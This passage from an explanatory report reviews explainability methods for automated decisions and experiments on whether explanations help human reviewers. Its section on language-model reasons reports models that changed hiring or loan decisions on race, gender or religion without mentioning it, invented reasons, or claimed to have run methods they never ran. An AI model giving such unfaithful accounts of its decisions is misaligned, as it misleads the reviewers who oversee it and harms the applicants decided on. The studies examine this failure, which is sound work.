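The reviewers who improved on a system generally had information that the system lacked, unlike the professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment. Hotline staff had read the allegation, and Jobindex recruiters could search for other candidates. But extra information is not enough. Judges also learn things at a hearing that are not in any score, and only a few in Angelova and colleagues' study used that information well.

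The time reviewers have also matters, although giving them more may not be the only way to help. Social workers in the randomised trial had only minutes to decide on a family. A simple score seems to have helped them spend those minutes on what was new, and the benefits were concentrated in the more complex cases. A system they had to check line by line would leave them less time for the case file.

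Reviewers' incentives differ sharply between these jobs. A Jobindex recruiter loses nothing by ignoring the AI's list. A judge who overrides a recommendation for release avoids the risk of public blame, but the defendant may be kept in jail. In Allegheny County, reviewers must give a written reason to override a top score but not to accept it. This rule favours investigation, which may protect a child but can also put an innocent family through an intrusive visit.

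Colleagues may correct some of an individual reviewer's bias. Allegheny staff discussed difficult reports with each other, and Grimon and Mills found that the score improved fairness more in larger teams. Reviewers less often get feedback on their decisions. Before the tool was introduced, Allegheny's hotline staff did not learn what had happened to the families they had assessed, so they could rarely find out which of their judgements were wrong.

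None of these studies changed one condition at a time, so they cannot show how much each condition contributed. The researchers also disagree about discretion. Cheng and colleagues credit the smaller racial gap to staff being free to disagree with the score, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues credit much of the improvement they found to a default that made disagreement harder. An agency could test this by removing the default for a random half of high-scoring reports and comparing the racial gap and the harm to children in the two halves.

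## How explanations are produced and whether they are accurate

Hotline staff in Allegheny County noticed some faulty scores because they could open the records behind them. An explanation should help people find such errors faster by showing which facts produced a score. But many explanations come from a second program that only estimates how the scoring program works, so they can be wrong even when the score is right.

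### Explaining a system or one decision

A global explanation describes how a system behaves overall, for example that each missed payment lowers a credit score by 10 points. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why a particular applicant was rejected.

A person who has lost a loan or a benefit mainly needs a local explanation. A reviewer also needs one, plus enough global knowledge to recognise what the system leaves out. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the COMPAS risk score ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to account for the charge themselves, and many may not know this. An auditor looking for discrimination needs a global explanation, because group disparities do not show up in individual cases. A court needs a local explanation to settle a dispute over one refused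 loan, but a global one to settle a claim that the model discriminates.

### Models that people can read

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can follow the whole calculation. Suppose a lender uses this formula and requires a score of at least 10:

score = income in thousands ÷ 2 − 10 × missed payments

An applicant who earns €30,000 and has missed one payment scores 15 − 10 = 5 and fails. The formula explains both how the system works and why this applicant failed.

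Short lists of if-then rules, small decision trees and additive models are also readable. An additive model draws a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. For example, income might raise the score steeply up to €40,000 and hardly at all after that. Because the results are added up, *explainable boosting machines*, a modern version developed at Microsoft, can show exactly how much each input contributed to every decision, according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025).

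Additive models are readable in principle, but some also include curves for pairs of inputs. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, finds that these curves are often too irregular for a practitioner to check against what they know about the subject. Models with Koike's much simpler curves were about as accurate as standard additive models on six datasets.

### LIME

A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow, or one whose owner keeps it secret. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains a black box's decision by imitating the black box around one case:

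1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's file, with different incomes and numbers of missed payments.
2. Run the black box on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the real file.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the black box's results.
5. Present the weights in the simple model as the explanation.

The fitting step looks for the simple model with the smallest total error, adding up over all the copies:

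closeness × (black box's output − simple model's output)²

Closeness is exp(−distance² ÷ width²), where the user chooses the width. A copy at a distance of one width counts 37% as much as an identical file, and a copy twice as far away counts 2% as much.

This procedure would recover the weights in the lender's score, half a point per thousand euros and minus ten points per missed payment, because the formula is already a weighted sum. A real black box's output may change direction sharply near the applicant, and then no weighted sum describes it well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring how closely the simple model matches the black box on the altered copies, and showing the user that figure.

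LIME can expose a bad model. In one example from the paper that introduced LIME, a model sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and was right 94% of the time on test data. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in the messages' headers and has nothing to do with religion. In the training data, 99% of the messages containing that word happened to be about atheism.

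### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which calculates how much each input raised or lowered a single result. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP starts from the score of a reference applicant, swaps in the real applicant's details one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step.

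Suppose the average applicant earns €36,000 and has missed 0.5 payments, which gives a score of 13. Lowering the income to the actual applicant's €30,000 contributes −3 points, and raising the missed payments to one contributes −5, so the applicant's score is 13 − 3 − 5 = 5.

The order of the swaps makes no difference here, but it does when inputs affect each other. Suppose the lender deducted the 10 points only from people earning less than €35,000, and the reference applicant earned €36,000 with no missed payments, for a score of 18. SHAP then averages over the possible orders:

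| Order of the swaps | Income contributes | Missed payment contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | −3 | −10 |
| Missed payment first | −13 | 0 |
| Average | −8 | −5 |

Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so SHAP software usually takes shortcuts. The general-purpose shortcut assumes that the inputs vary independently, according to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022). Inputs are often related, though. For example, people on low incomes are probably more likely to miss payments. SHAP is still increasingly common in credit-scoring research, and *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes its use with models that combine many decision trees.

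### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the result. The lender's applicant would have passed with an income of €40,000 (20 − 10 = 10) or with no missed payment (15 − 0 = 15). A program can find such changes without looking inside the model by searching for small edits to the file that reverse the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three purposes for these explanations: to understand a decision, to contest it, and to get a different one in future.

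Someone has to decide which changes to a person's data count as small, for example, whether an extra €10,000 a year is a smaller change than one fewer missed payment. A pensioner can do little about either, at least until the missed payment drops off the record.

A true reason can also be bad advice if several rules apply at once. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for US public housing with assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home. A language model correctly explained that the assets were too high, but if the family reduced them and reapplied, the housing authority would refuse it again because of the home.

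Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on rules for housing, food assistance, student aid and computer access. When a refusal had several reasons, 37% of the explanations that fully named one true reason cited nothing the applicant could change to reverse the refusal. The most advanced models did far better, with 92% to 99% of their explanations including enough to reverse it. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal helped the weaker models. An agency can check an explanation by making the suggested change in a copy of the file and running the decision again.

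### When explanations disagree

The methods emphasise different things even for a two-input formula. SHAP attributes more of the outcome to the missed payment than to income, while the counterfactual shows that changing either one would be enough to change the outcome. Both explanations are correct, but an applicant who received only one would get a different idea of what went wrong depending on which one it was.

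With complicated models, explanations can contradict each other outright. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often seen them disagree about the same prediction. One had a loan refusal in which one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against. To measure disagreement, the researchers compared the most important factors on each list:

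agreement = factors on both lists ÷ length of each list

If two methods each name five factors and share three, agreement is 0.6. The researchers also compared the order of the factors and whether each raised or lowered the score, and found frequent disagreement across several types of model. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

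*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. That would make explanations more consistent, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

A single method can also give different answers depending on its settings. In SHAP, the choice of reference applicant can change which factor looks most important:

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Income contributes | Missed payment contributes |
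|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (€36,000, 0.5 missed payments) | 13 | −3 | −5 |
| Average approved applicant (€50,000, 0.4 missed payments) | 21 | −10 | −6 |

A LIME explanation depends heavily on how far the altered copies range from the real file. If the lender's score ignored income above €35,000, copies spread evenly between €25,000 and €35,000 would show income adding half a point per thousand euros. Copies spread evenly between €20,000 and €50,000 would show a quarter of a point for the same applicant and model. The copies are also random, so two runs with identical settings can differ. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty.

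Programming mistakes are another risk. While developing the tests for *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the researchers found that the obvious way of reading LIME's output reversed the direction of every factor. They now check for this by running LIME on a model in which one factor is known to raise the result. Any lender could run the same check with a formula as simple as the one above.

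### Proxies in accurate explanations

A faithful explanation can still fail to show that a decision disadvantages a protected group. For the Dutch benefits model, a faithful explanation would have listed "age of citizen service number", which few parents or officials would have recognised as a proxy for migration background. To find a proxy, an auditor has to check how the factor relates to people's protected traits and compare results across groups.

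An explanation can also suggest that a model uses race when it does not. Rudin describes how the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an approximation can use race to predict the scores well even if COMPAS never uses it. The approximation therefore could not establish how COMPAS worked, though COMPAS may still be unfair.

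People can also deliberately make explanations that conceal a model's bias, so an explanation from the organisation under investigation is weak evidence of fairness.

### Reasons written by language models

A language model can explain its decision in ordinary sentences, either in a summary for the user or in a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that many models produce before they answer. This text is not a record of the model's calculation. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *incomplete* explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from *unsound* ones, which cite something that did not.

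Researchers found an example of incomplete explanations when they had GPT-3.5, an older model, choose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills and age, but never cited gender in 100 trials. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) builds a measure from this kind of comparison, by checking whether the factors that most affect a model's answers are also the ones cited most often in its explanations.

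*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found the same problem in newer models that screened real résumés. The models were told not to discriminate, and in simple tests they barely did. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the employer or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. One model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the signal of race or gender was changed, and its reasoning mentioned neither trait in any of these cases. Some reversals may have been chance variation between runs, but that does not explain the model's 10% to 11% gap in interview rates.

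Removing names did not solve the problem, because the models still favoured candidates who belonged to the alumni networks of historically Black colleges over those who belonged to the networks of mostly White ones. Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the models' internal representations of race and gender, which kept the gaps below 2.5%. This requires access to the model's internals, which employers who rent a model from a large company usually lack.

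In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched more broadly for unmentioned factors in hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. They had a language model suggest factors that might affect the decisions, changed one factor at a time in hundreds or thousands of files, and counted how often the decision changed. They called a factor unmentioned if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the changed decisions. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured candidates whose files suggested they were Black, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points. In loans, two models approved formally written applications more often, a bias nobody had thought to test for before.

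In the clearest example, two loan applications differed in one sentence about religion, and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. Its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejected application and an acceptable weakness in the approved one. A reviewer who saw only one of these explanations would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

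A model that mentions race more often in its reasoning is not necessarily less biased. The reasoning of another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, its reasoning described such details as irrelevant. A reader cannot tell from that description whether a detail affected the decision, and has to change the detail and run the file again to find out.

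The gaps in these studies mostly favour women and minorities, but they can disadvantage other groups. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that language models penalised disabled candidates, and traced the pattern to the training stage meant to make models behave well. Stereotypes can also persist in how models describe candidates. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), models used warmer adjectives for women and more forceful ones for men, although the résumés matched.

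### Evidence in favour of stated reasons

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that stated reasons are more informative than such results suggest. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do in a similar case. Other language models played the observer, with and without the explanation, for 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

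gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers' accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the gain is 20%, because accuracy improved by 4 of the 20 points possible. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and a model's own explanations helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every observer made the wrong prediction. In one dataset, on income, these failures were no more common when the two cases differed in sex or race.

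These results are compatible with the hiring studies. Suppose experience determines the outcome of 95 of 100 applications and gender determines the other five. An explanation that mentions only experience helps predict most decisions, but omits the influence of gender, which is what a discrimination auditor is looking for.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models that reason at length before answering are generally more faithful, but not completely so. Arcuschin and colleagues found no such improvement when they compared one reasoning model with a similar ordinary model on loan decisions. Most of the models in the hiring studies date from 2025, so an employer using a newer one should repeat the tests.

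Luo and colleagues suggest changing the decision to fit the explanation. Their program asks a model for an answer and its reasons, deletes every fact the model did not cite as a reason, and asks again in a fresh session. On questions with a planted hint, the correlation between a factor's real effect and how often explanations cited it rose from about 0.3 to about 0.9. In hiring, this method would delete a candidate's gender if the model did not cite it at first, but would keep a college the model cited as a strength, even if the college revealed the candidate's race.

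Language models are also used to turn SHAP's numbers into sentences, which adds a new source of error. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found that models often wrote plausible falsehoods, most commonly by presenting a factor in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. For the lender's applicant, this would be like giving a high income as a reason for refusal. When nothing in the data seemed to support the decision, a model sometimes made up a reason. A model asked to run SHAP may also not do so. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), a study of record matching, none of the three models carried out a formal explanation method, although some responses claimed to have used one.

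### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models rather than black boxes with explanations added afterwards. An explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation is right for 90% of applicants, the other 10% get a false account, and nobody can tell which applicants those are.

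Complicated models also leave more room for human error. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one mistake in their file. Rudin reports that three rules using only age and the number of past crimes predict reoffending about as accurately, and a defendant can check those facts quickly. Rudin argues that agencies still buy black-box models partly because companies can't charge much for such simple rules.

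The Dutch affair gives this argument some support, because the scorecards' list of weights revealed the nationality indicator, and a black-box model has no such list. But a readable model helps only people who are allowed to see it, and the officials who checked the files never saw the scorecards.

### Accuracy and scale

Rudin calls it a myth that models must be less accurate to be readable, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats the claim, and explainable boosting machines are often about as accurate as leading black boxes. But some comparisons find that readable models are less accurate. These comparisons usually report AUC, which for loans is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repays. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

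*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black-box model and 0.900 for a readable additive model. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a larger comparison from 2015, in which combinations of many models had an AUC advantage of 0.03 to 0.05 in credit scoring. With an advantage of 0.04, a model correctly ranks four more of every 100 pairs of one borrower who defaults and one who repays. That could matter to people whom lenders wrongly refuse, but simple scorecards are still the norm in regulated consumer lending.

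The choice of readable model also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven readable models on 79 yes-or-no prediction tasks and found that none was consistently best. A poor result from one readable model therefore doesn't show that a lender needs a black box, because another readable model might do better.

Large models pretrained on huge numbers of artificial tables have strengthened the case for black boxes since Rudin wrote. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that ranks 11th of 99 methods on a benchmark of 51 datasets, with several similar models above it. Such rankings reflect how often one method beats another, not by how much, so a benefits office can't use them to work out how many more errors it would avoid with such a model.

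Readable models also cannot process the raw text of a résumé or a caseworker's notes. As a compromise, a language model could extract facts, such as years of experience or a licence, and a readable formula could score them. Applicants could then correct the extracted facts, although the language model might still extract them less accurately for some groups.

When a decision depends on a few dozen recorded facts, as most credit and benefits decisions do, anyone who wants to use a black-box model should have to justify choosing it over an interpretable one. They can do this by running both models on the same past cases and reporting how many errors the black-box model avoids, and for whom.

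## Whether explanations improve reviewers' decisions

Even an explanation that names the right factors helps correct a wrong decision only if the reviewer reads it, understands it, notices from it that this particular result is wrong, and then changes the decision in the right direction. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 100 applicants and reviewers succeed at each of these four steps 80% of the time. They would correct only about 41 of the refusals (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). They might also overturn some correct decisions, which this calculation leaves out.

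### Reading and understanding

Reading explanations takes reviewers time. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022), 600 people each made 14 short decisions with advice from an AI. The survey took about 10 minutes without explanations and 12 to 13 with them, though participants may have spent some of the extra time answering questions about the explanations. If explanations slowed a benefits office by the same proportion, it would need about 31 reviewers instead of 25 to check every case.

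People understand a simple model better when they can see how it works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 1,250 people to estimate the prices of flats in New York with help from a model. Everyone who had the model got the same prediction for each flat. Some also saw its formula, with either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and others did not. People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, while those who saw the eight-input formula did worse than people who saw no formula. A model that is readable in principle can therefore still confuse its users.

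Charts can also be hard to read. In the parole experiment in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, participants watched a short video about a chart showing how biased the AI was and against whom, then correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and the disadvantaged group 60% of the time. The researchers call this a high degree of understanding, but a reviewer who misidentifies the disadvantaged group may correct for the bias in the wrong direction.

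### Spotting the faulty case

In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, understanding a model did not help people notice its mistakes. Participants estimated the prices of flats with the help of the model's predictions. One flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who could see this in the model's formula gave estimates closer to the wrong price than those who could not. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average.

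The researchers suspect that information overload led people studying the formula to pay less attention to the flat. Similarly, an official studying a list of weighted indicators could overlook that the applicant is a nurse on night shifts.

For ordinary flats, people followed the two-input formula no more closely than the eight-input model whose workings they could not see. On average, they would have done better by copying the model's predictions.

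### Accepting good and bad advice alike

Earlier studies often reported that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those studies was usually much better at the task than the participants, so anything that made people follow it more often would have looked like an improvement. In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI, which scored 87% by itself.

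*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its recommendation, the figure was 88%, which was not a significant difference.

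The average combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and may have learned to rely on it less. Even explanations written by a person did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews.

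Those systems were far weaker than the language models of late 2026, but newer experiments have produced similar results. In one, people screened real entries to an MIT Solve competition for social projects. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that a language model's recommendations without explanations improved their decisions. Adding a written rationale made people follow the advice more often without improving the decisions, and made them less likely to challenge it when it was wrong. The researchers judged decisions against those of four human experts, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, so advice counted as wrong when it differed from the experts' decisions.

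Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw explanations, but their accuracy stayed the same as with the prediction alone. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no difference in confidence whether the AI explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty or gave no explanation.

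A few studies found that explanations improved people's decisions, as their supporters hope. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, members of the public interpreted radiology reports. When both they and the AI had been wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved them towards the right answer. A flawed explanation can help people notice that the AI's answer is wrong, provided they know enough to recognise the flaw.

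### What the pooled studies found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of this research, though it is only indirectly about explanations. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were in decision-making tasks. Combinations did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

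People advised by an AI can do better than people working alone and still do worse than the AI, as the hotel review study shows. Most of these experiments also gave participants no chance to learn from feedback. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which reanalyses the same data, reports that only 10 of 74 studies told participants whether their decisions had been right, and that none tested the effect of feedback by giving it to only some participants.

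A newer meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), finds that people do better with an AI that explains its outputs than with no AI, but only slightly better than with an AI that gives no explanation. Studies with a higher risk of bias in their methods reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller still. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

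Reviews of medical studies seem to disagree because they compare different things. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 13 studies of performance, of which five found that explanations helped, six found no effect and two found harm. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports positive effects on diagnosis in 23 of 34 studies. But one of its examples, a rise in accuracy from 82.5% to 88.5%, measures the combined effect of the AI and its explanations. An employer who reads that explanations improve decisions should check whether the comparison group had the same AI without explanations.

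### When the explanation shows gender

Reviewers may object when they see that a system used gender. Schoeffer and colleagues tested whether such objections lead to better decisions. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. They all received the same AI recommendations. The AI's mistakes matched gender stereotypes, with some female professors labeled as teachers and some male teachers labeled as professors. One group saw highlights on job-related words, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", another saw them on gender-related words, such as "husband" or a pronoun, and the rest saw no highlights.

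Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people who saw gendered words highlighted rated the AI's fairness at 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.53 among those who saw job-related words highlighted, although the recommendations were identical. The first group also overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often, but their overrides were no more accurate. Participants were right 58% of the time with gendered words highlighted, 57% with job-related words and 59% without highlights, and these differences were not significant.

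From the highlighted word "husband", a reviewer can learn that the model used gender, but not whether this woman is a professor. Suppose the AI labels 100 women as teachers, and 40 of them are actually professors. A reviewer who dislikes the use of gender and overrides 30 of the labels without other information will, on average, correct 12 wrong labels and make 18 correct ones wrong.

Whether such overrides make decisions fairer depends on how fairness is measured. Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of female professors and 22% of male professors for teachers. Highlighting gendered words halved this gap, from 19.3 to 9.7 percentage points, but did not make people better at recognising mistakes. They mistook fewer female professors for teachers but, apparently, more male ones, and the smaller gap does not help a man who loses an interview through such a mistake. Highlighting job-related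 words widened the gap because people trusted the stereotyped recommendations more.

An employer might accept this shift in errors if it knows that its system underrates women. The shift would be harmful if the system were already fair or favoured women, as several language models do in hiring tests. A reviewer cannot tell which of these is the case from an explanation that mentions gender.

### When the bias works through a proxy

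*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) compared an AI that used gender directly with one that used the applicant's college, where a women's college acted as a proxy for gender. The study analysed responses from 350 people who judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. The AI predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time, a selection ratio of 0.67.

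Each participant judged ten applicants and was then told that the AI had failed the four-fifths rule. Some of those who saw applicants' colleges also learned which colleges were attended mostly by women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

| Comparison | AI uses gender | AI uses college |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, compared with none | People noticed the unfairness more; selection ratio fell | No change in noticing; selection ratio fell |
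| Explanations after disclosure, compared with before | No significant change in the ratio | People noticed more; selection ratio rose |
| Explanations and disclosure, compared with neither | People noticed more; no significant change in the ratio | People noticed more; no significant change in the ratio |

Explanations therefore made decisions less fair even when people recognised the bias. They seem to have given people reasons to agree with the biased AI. Participants who saw that a women's college counted against an applicant wrote that she had not gone to "a good college". Without explanations, people relied on their own opinions of the colleges. One participant still trusted the AI after the disclosure, reasoning that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

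Telling people about both the bias and the proxy reversed the harm from the explanations but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. That drop is partly due to the study's design, because the researchers had assigned genders to real loan records so that the women repaid less often, and following the bias therefore improved a participant's score. The before-and-after comparison also lacks a group that judged a second set of applicants without disclosure, so practice may have contributed to the change.

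The last row of the table is the most useful for an employer. An office that already shows explanations has a good reason to tell reviewers about known proxies, but this experiment gives no reason to expect fairer decisions if an office with neither explanations nor proxy information adds both. An office that knows its model penalises women's colleges should correct the model if it can. Some participants could not remember which colleges were which, and a real reviewer would have many more proxies to remember.

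### Measures that can help

In a third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 people estimate the price of every flat before seeing the model. People who then saw the model's formula were no longer worse at correcting its mistakes than people who did not, but they were no better either. Making their own estimates first may have led them to look at each flat properly.

The drawback is that reviewers must do most of the work of an unaided decision on every file. However, the office gets a record of what its staff would have decided alone, and can use Green and Chen's formula to calculate how strongly the advice influenced each reviewer. A strong average influence is a good sign only if bad advice influences reviewers less than good advice does.

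This order may not suit every task. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026) compares advice that people saw while judging with advice they saw at another time, and concludes that no single arrangement is best. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) finds that combining independent judgements by the person and the AI is more accurate than having the AI advise the person. The drawback for decisions about benefits or jobs is that, if a formula combines the two judgements, the reviewer can no longer override the result and nobody has weighed the case as a whole.

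**Pointing out unusual cases.** Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a red message that pointed out a flat's odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among 800 new participants, those who saw the message moved further from the model's excessive prices, and seeing the formula no longer had a significant effect. A reviewer can read such a message in a few seconds. However, the researchers already knew which flats were unusual. An office would need a separate program to find such cases and would have to check how many it misses.

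In a study by Bansal and colleagues, participants' accuracy on beer reviews rose from 82% to 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. No group saw recommendations without confidence, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the confidence figure. The researchers first had to correct these figures, which did not match how often the model was right. When the researchers added arguments for the second most likely answer in low-confidence cases, people agreed with the AI less often in those cases. Their overall accuracy did not improve, however, and a reviewer who doubts the AI still has to be able to work out the right answer.

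*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) finds that explanations rarely help a person and an AI working together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research suggesting that the effect of an explanation depends on how much effort it saves someone checking the advice. A list of weights saves little, because the reviewer still has to establish whether the facts are right. A reviewer can check "No signature on page 3" in seconds if there is a link to the page. This may be why access to the underlying records seems to have helped staff in Allegheny County notice faulty scores. Easier checking helps with errors of fact, but a reviewer can confirm that an applicant attended a particular college and still miss that the college is a proxy for a protected characteristic.

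**Showing the system's measured bias.** The parole experiment reports the largest improvement in fairness of any study here, but probably overstates it. Its 48 participants made decisions alone, with an AI, and with an AI and the bias chart, in varying orders. The average gap between Black and White candidates' rates of wrongful parole refusal was 40 percentage points when participants decided alone and 17 when they had the AI and the chart. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, and ease-of-use ratings fell from 76 to 65 out of 100.

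People made 8 decisions alone but 32 with the chart, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. If someone wrongly refuses 40% of suitable candidates regardless of race, the expected gap between races is 36 points with two suitable candidates of each race, as in the 8 decisions made alone. With eight of each, as in the 32 decisions made with the chart, it is 19 points. The reported improvement is therefore close to what chance alone would produce. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the different numbers would not matter, but a repeat with equal numbers of decisions would settle the question.

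### What developers and auditors can find

Explanations may be more useful to developers and auditors than to a reviewer with one file, because developers and auditors can examine a model before anyone uses it and compare thousands of cases. In the flat-price experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the model's formula, saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed their three-bathroom flat accordingly, although the same formula distracted participants. LIME explanations likewise showed that the message classifier relied on words in the headers.

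These examples show experts finding faults, but not how often an auditor with explanations finds more faults than an auditor without them. The research on that is less encouraging. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* says explanations can help developers find faults, but cites work in which they were ineffective at revealing spurious correlations, accidental patterns a model picks up from its training data. Bansal and colleagues cite studies in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much.

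Explanations are also a poor test for discrimination. An auditor who looked only at the highlighted words in the professor and teacher experiment would probably have approved the model that used job-related words and rejected the one that used gendered words. The two models made the same mistakes about the same people on the experiment's biographies, which the auditor would have discovered by comparing their error rates for men and women. An auditor can still use explanations to decide what to test, such as the effect of a college that carries surprising weight.

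An organisation can test whether explanations help its own auditors by planting faults in copies of a model, such as adding a proxy for ethnicity or reversing the effect of a factor. It would give explanations to a randomly chosen half of the auditors, then compare how many faults each half finds, how many false alarms it raises and how long it takes.

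## Giving affected people reasons and a way to contest

The person affected by a decision can usually tell whether the facts behind it are right, but a reviewer who reads the explanation often cannot. For example, a mother knows whether she signed a nursery contract, and a driver knows where the car was on a given day. An organisation that gives people reasons and lets them respond can therefore learn facts missing from its files.

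### From notice to correction

Contesting a decision takes several steps, and a failure at any of them can leave an error in place. Suppose a benefits office refuses a claim that a model has flagged:

1. The office tells the claimant that software helped to make the decision. Otherwise she may never suspect a data error.
2. It gives reasons she can answer. "You did not meet our criteria" is useless to her, but "we have no payslip for March" is not.
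3. It lets her add facts, by telephone or on paper as well as online, and before the money stops if possible.
4. Someone with the authority to change the result looks again. This should be a different person from the one who refused the claim.
5. The office corrects the result. It pays what it owes, repairs the record and informs any other body that received the wrong data.
6. It looks for other claimants with the same error and corrects their results too, even if they never complained.

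Articles 14 and 15 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention mainly cover what the affected person can learn and do. An office can easily neglect the last step because nobody is waiting for an answer.

### What the reasons must contain

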